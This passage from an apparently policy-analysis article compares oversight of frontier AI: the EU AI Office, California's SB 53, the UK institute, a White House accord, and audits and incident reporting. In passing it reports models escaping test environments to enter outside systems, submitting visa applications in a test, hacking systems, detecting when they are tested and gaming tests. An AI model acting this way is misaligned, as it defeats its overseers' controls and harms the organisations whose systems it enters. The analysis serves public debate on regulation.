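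Congress has several bills to choose from, including the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which De Mooy says provides for independent audits and security tests. But in late October Baird described Congress and the president as far from consensus, and any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. She wants Congress to set up a bipartisan commission that would make a first report within six months.

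Australia's government has proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent accessed a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. Australia is responding to a warning sign, whereas most of the regulators discussed earlier got new powers or were replaced only after people had died or lost their savings.

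### How they compare

In this table, "strong" means the law secures the feature, or would if Congress adopted the proposal. "Partial" means the feature exists with a serious gap, and "weak" means it barely exists or depends on goodwill. New York and Illinois would probably get ratings similar to California's.

| Body | Mandate | Checkable standard | Access to precursors and tests | Published reasons and challenge | Independent scrutiny | Scheduled review |
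|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial | By August 2028 |
| California, under SB 53 | Strong | Weak | Partial | Partial | Weak | Yearly from 2027 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Weak | Weak | Partial | Partial | Partial | None in law |
| White House accord | Weak | Weak | Partial | Weak | Partial | None |
| Secret US review | Weak | Not public | Partial | Weak | None known | None known |
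| FINRA-style body (proposed) | Weak at first | Undecided | Partial at first | Undecided | Partial | Undecided |
| Sunstein's commission (proposed) | Strong | Undecided | Strong | Strong | Partial | Undecided |

An elected president negotiated the accord, which gives it a little input legitimacy, and voters can blame Trump for choosing self-regulation. Its mandate doesn't earn a better rating because no elected official has decided how much risk the companies may take, and any company can leave. The EU's law, by contrast, passed the European Parliament by 523 votes to 46.

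California's "strong" rating is open to the opposite complaint, that its voters are a tiny share of the people these models affect. The same is true of any national regulator in this field. SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose information and keep their word, which imposes very little on people elsewhere.

The AI Office gets only "partial" for scrutiny, although a panel of independent experts can alert it to dangerous models. The Commission, which the AI Office is part of, chooses the panel and also spends public money on developing Europe's AI industry. Before Fukushima, Japan's nuclear regulator similarly belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power. Developers can challenge a Commission fine in court, and a business that builds on a model can file a complaint about its developer. Ordinary Europeans have much less chance to object when the AI Office fails to act against a risky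 model.

Sunstein's plan does well on the tests of reasons and challenge because courts would review the commission's rules and fines. But judges are poor at spotting errors in a risk estimate, so the commission would also need outside technical critics.

### Standards that companies write for themselves

None of the overseers has published a level of safety that outsiders could check, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model's safeguards must stop.

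The EU comes closest. Its code of practice asks developers to say in advance which levels of risk they would find unacceptable and to show that their models stay below them. The AI Office can question those levels. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show in some other way that it complies with the law.

In California, each company's published plan is effectively the standard. Suppose one developer promises that outside testers will spend 200 hours trying to get help with biological weapons from every new model, while another promises "appropriate testing". The attorney general could catch only the first developer breaking its promise, so a cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise as little as possible. The state could weaken this incentive by publishing a yearly comparison of the plans that lists the promises too vague to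 check.

The accord has the same weakness, because each company will write its own minimum standards in January. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might be firmer.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

In October an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that this incident prompted the task force's first action. Anthropic had also disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

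A regulator should collect reports of precursors like these, but California would probably not have received reports of most of them under SB 53. The law covers four kinds of critical incident, and three require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a company loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A model that breaks into a database without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer falls outside all four. Ziosi also concludes that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

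The EU's rules are broader. Developers that follow its code have between two and fifteen days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm, and serious cybersecurity breaches count even if nobody is injured.

The American task force could build the best record of near misses, because its planned system covers breaches, hacks and jailbreaks in general. Its leaders have warned companies that "delayed notification" will "not be tolerated". But they haven't said what would happen to a company that reports late, or promised immunity to one that reports promptly. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA because they know in advance how the authorities will treat them. AI companies wouldn't know this, so their lawyers might advise them not to report.

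### An auditor who reports to the company

The accord has one advantage over SB 53 in that it provides for outside audits, so it gets "partial" for scrutiny while California gets "weak". But these audits may add little to public trust. Each company hires its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest, and the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. The commitments don't specify what the auditor may see, and nobody outside the company has a right to read the result.

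The task force could improve this without new legislation by asking each company to publish the auditor's name, the contract terms and a short public version of the findings, with a date for each. It could also ask companies to let the auditor speak directly to the government if the board ignores a serious warning. Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives could also dismiss an auditor's warnings if the report goes only to the company.

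Britain could make a similarly easy improvement by requiring its institute to publish a list of the frontier models it asked to test but couldn't. Parliament would then at least know where the gaps in testing were.

### Six arrangements and six questions

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* compares a wider range of arrangements. Besides the EU's AI Act, the British institute and AI companies' voluntary commitments, it covers sentencing software in American courts, the FDA's regulation of medical devices that use AI, and international nuclear inspections, which people often suggest as a model for AI. It rates each one as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six dimensions:

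- **Legitimacy:** whether officials justify decisions in terms that the people bound by them could accept
- **Accountability:** whether Bovens's three conditions (information, debate and consequences) hold before an independent forum
- **Corrigibility:** whether someone outside can correct or stop the AI system
- **Non-domination:** whether the people affected can effectively contest decisions
- **Subsidiarity:** whether decisions happen at the lowest level that can handle them
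- **Resilience:** whether the arrangement would keep working if part of it failed

| Arrangement | Dimensions rated strained or failing |
|---|---|
| FDA and medical AI | 1 of 6 |
| Nuclear inspections | 2 of 6 |
| Sentencing software | 3 of 6 |
| EU AI Act | 3 of 6 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 of 6 |
| Voluntary commitments | 6 of 6 |

The British institute gets "adequate" for accountability but "failing" for corrigibility. It is fairly open about its work, but it can't stop anything.

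The study also distinguishes between reasons why outsiders may be unable to see what is going on. Sentencing software is opaque mainly because its makers keep its workings secret, so a court could solve the problem by ordering them to disclose how it works. Disclosure helps much less when a model behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested, which some models can do with nearly 80% accuracy. It also helps less when a company sets the test, runs it and interprets the result, as with the voluntary commitments.

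According to the study, legitimacy and non-domination are strained more consistently than corrigibility and resilience, which depend more on good institutional design. The evidence for this is thin. Non-domination is rated strained or failing in five of the six cases and legitimacy in four, compared with three each for corrigibility and resilience. If a second rater raised one legitimacy rating to "adequate", legitimacy would match corrigibility and resilience.

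One person devised the framework and gave all 36 ratings, and the study acknowledges that others might disagree. It also acknowledges a deeper problem: the most capable systems have the youngest and weakest institutions. Voluntary commitments might do badly because AI models are hard to understand or because the commitments are voluntary, and six cases aren't enough to tell which. The ratings also predate both the White House accord and the AI Office's power to fine. Some of the strain in the EU comes from national governments that were slow to appoint authorities, which matters less for frontier models because the Commission itself enforces the rules for them.

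The FDA's good result is still encouraging, because it suggests that clear legal powers and long experience can make up for a lot of technical difficulty. The FDA also partly solves the problem of products that keep changing by letting a company get approval for a set of future changes along with the device itself. Only changes outside that set need a new review. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer make routine updates but require new tests before it connects a model to new tools. However, according to the study, a model that can game its tests could game those limits too.

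### Promises first or powers first

Supporters of voluntary oversight argue that it can start quickly and adapt. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves questions unanswered. Trump has argued that models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily. Ziosi says that governments may lock in ineffective policies if they act too early, but may expose the public to serious harm if they wait.

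The EU's AI Act shows how slow law can be. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add most of the rules on general-purpose models while negotiating the bill. The Commission could not fine a developer under those rules until more than five years after the proposal.

A binding law doesn't have to take five years. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect three months later. The accord's signatories gave themselves about the same time, from 29 September to 31 December 2026, to hire auditors. Getting to a signature took longer in California, where the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

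The argument about learning is stronger, because nobody yet knows which tests best predict dangerous behaviour, and a company can change a promised test in a week. But others can learn from a voluntary scheme only if somebody publishes what worked. Under the accord, two companies could find the same flaw in their controls, and neither would have to tell the other or the public.

The main objection to voluntary oversight is that nobody can punish a broken pledge. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord. Suppose a company could earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model before its auditor had finished, but would lose $200 million in business if people found out. Even if it were certain to be found out, the company would still gain $800 million by breaking its pledge.

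The power to punish isn't enough if the punishment is small. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which a company of that size takes in about every ten and a half minutes. The EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion. Together with the lost business, that fine would make breaking the rule unprofitable only if the company thought the chance of discovery was above about 59%, so a regulator that can impose large fines still needs inspectors.

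A public pledge can be enforced to some extent. A company that lies about keeping its pledge may be liable for deceiving its customers or investors, and the government can apply informal pressure, as Anthropic's nineteen-day shutdown suggests. However, the law against deception does little about a company that openly drops its pledge, and nobody can tell whether officials apply informal pressure fairly.

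Lawsuits could also restrain AI companies. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wants "robust legal liability" along with regulation, and OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack. The threat of damages may well make companies more careful about ordinary harm. It is a weaker deterrent against catastrophe, because a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth.

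In September 2026 the main sponsors of the binding laws in California, New York and Illinois also urged developers to agree immediately on a voluntary framework for pacing AI development, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) said the framework should be "independently verifiable by third parties" and should not replace government action. The accord reached later that month included outside auditors but did not address the pace of development.

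A voluntary scheme that later becomes mandatory could combine the advantages of both, as in the plan for a FINRA-style body. The plan's weakness is that the process must prove itself before it becomes mandatory. Companies could always ask for another year of trials, and politicians would have an excuse to agree after a year without incidents. Congress would do better to set the date now, with the scheme becoming mandatory then unless legislators vote to postpone it. The details of the tests could stay flexible until that date.

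### Rules that only large firms can afford

Early regulation may also protect the companies already in the lead. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 2% for one with $500 million. A 30-day wait before release hurts a company with one product more than a company with twenty.

California reduces this problem by imposing its heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. This leaves a gap in protection, because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. The computing threshold also leaves a gap, because training is becoming more efficient and because, as De Mooy points out, developers can give a model dangerous abilities after its main training without crossing the threshold. She would use computing power only as a first screen and then test what the model can do.

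Voluntary schemes can also favour large firms. Six companies negotiated the accord with the president and will now meet to develop standards that their smaller competitors may eventually have to follow. De Mooy worries that researchers, small firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place on the approved-access list. If a FINRA-style body became mandatory, its founding members could influence the tests new rivals had to pass.

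This is more a reason to be careful about who writes the rules and who pays for them than a reason to have no rules. A regulator could charge fees in proportion to revenue, run the basic safety tests for small developers at no cost, and reserve seats on its standards committee for people who don't work for any AI company. It could also publish the criteria for early access and let any organisation apply. Companies with large legal departments would still have an advantage, but a small developer with a safe model would have a realistic way to show that it was safe.
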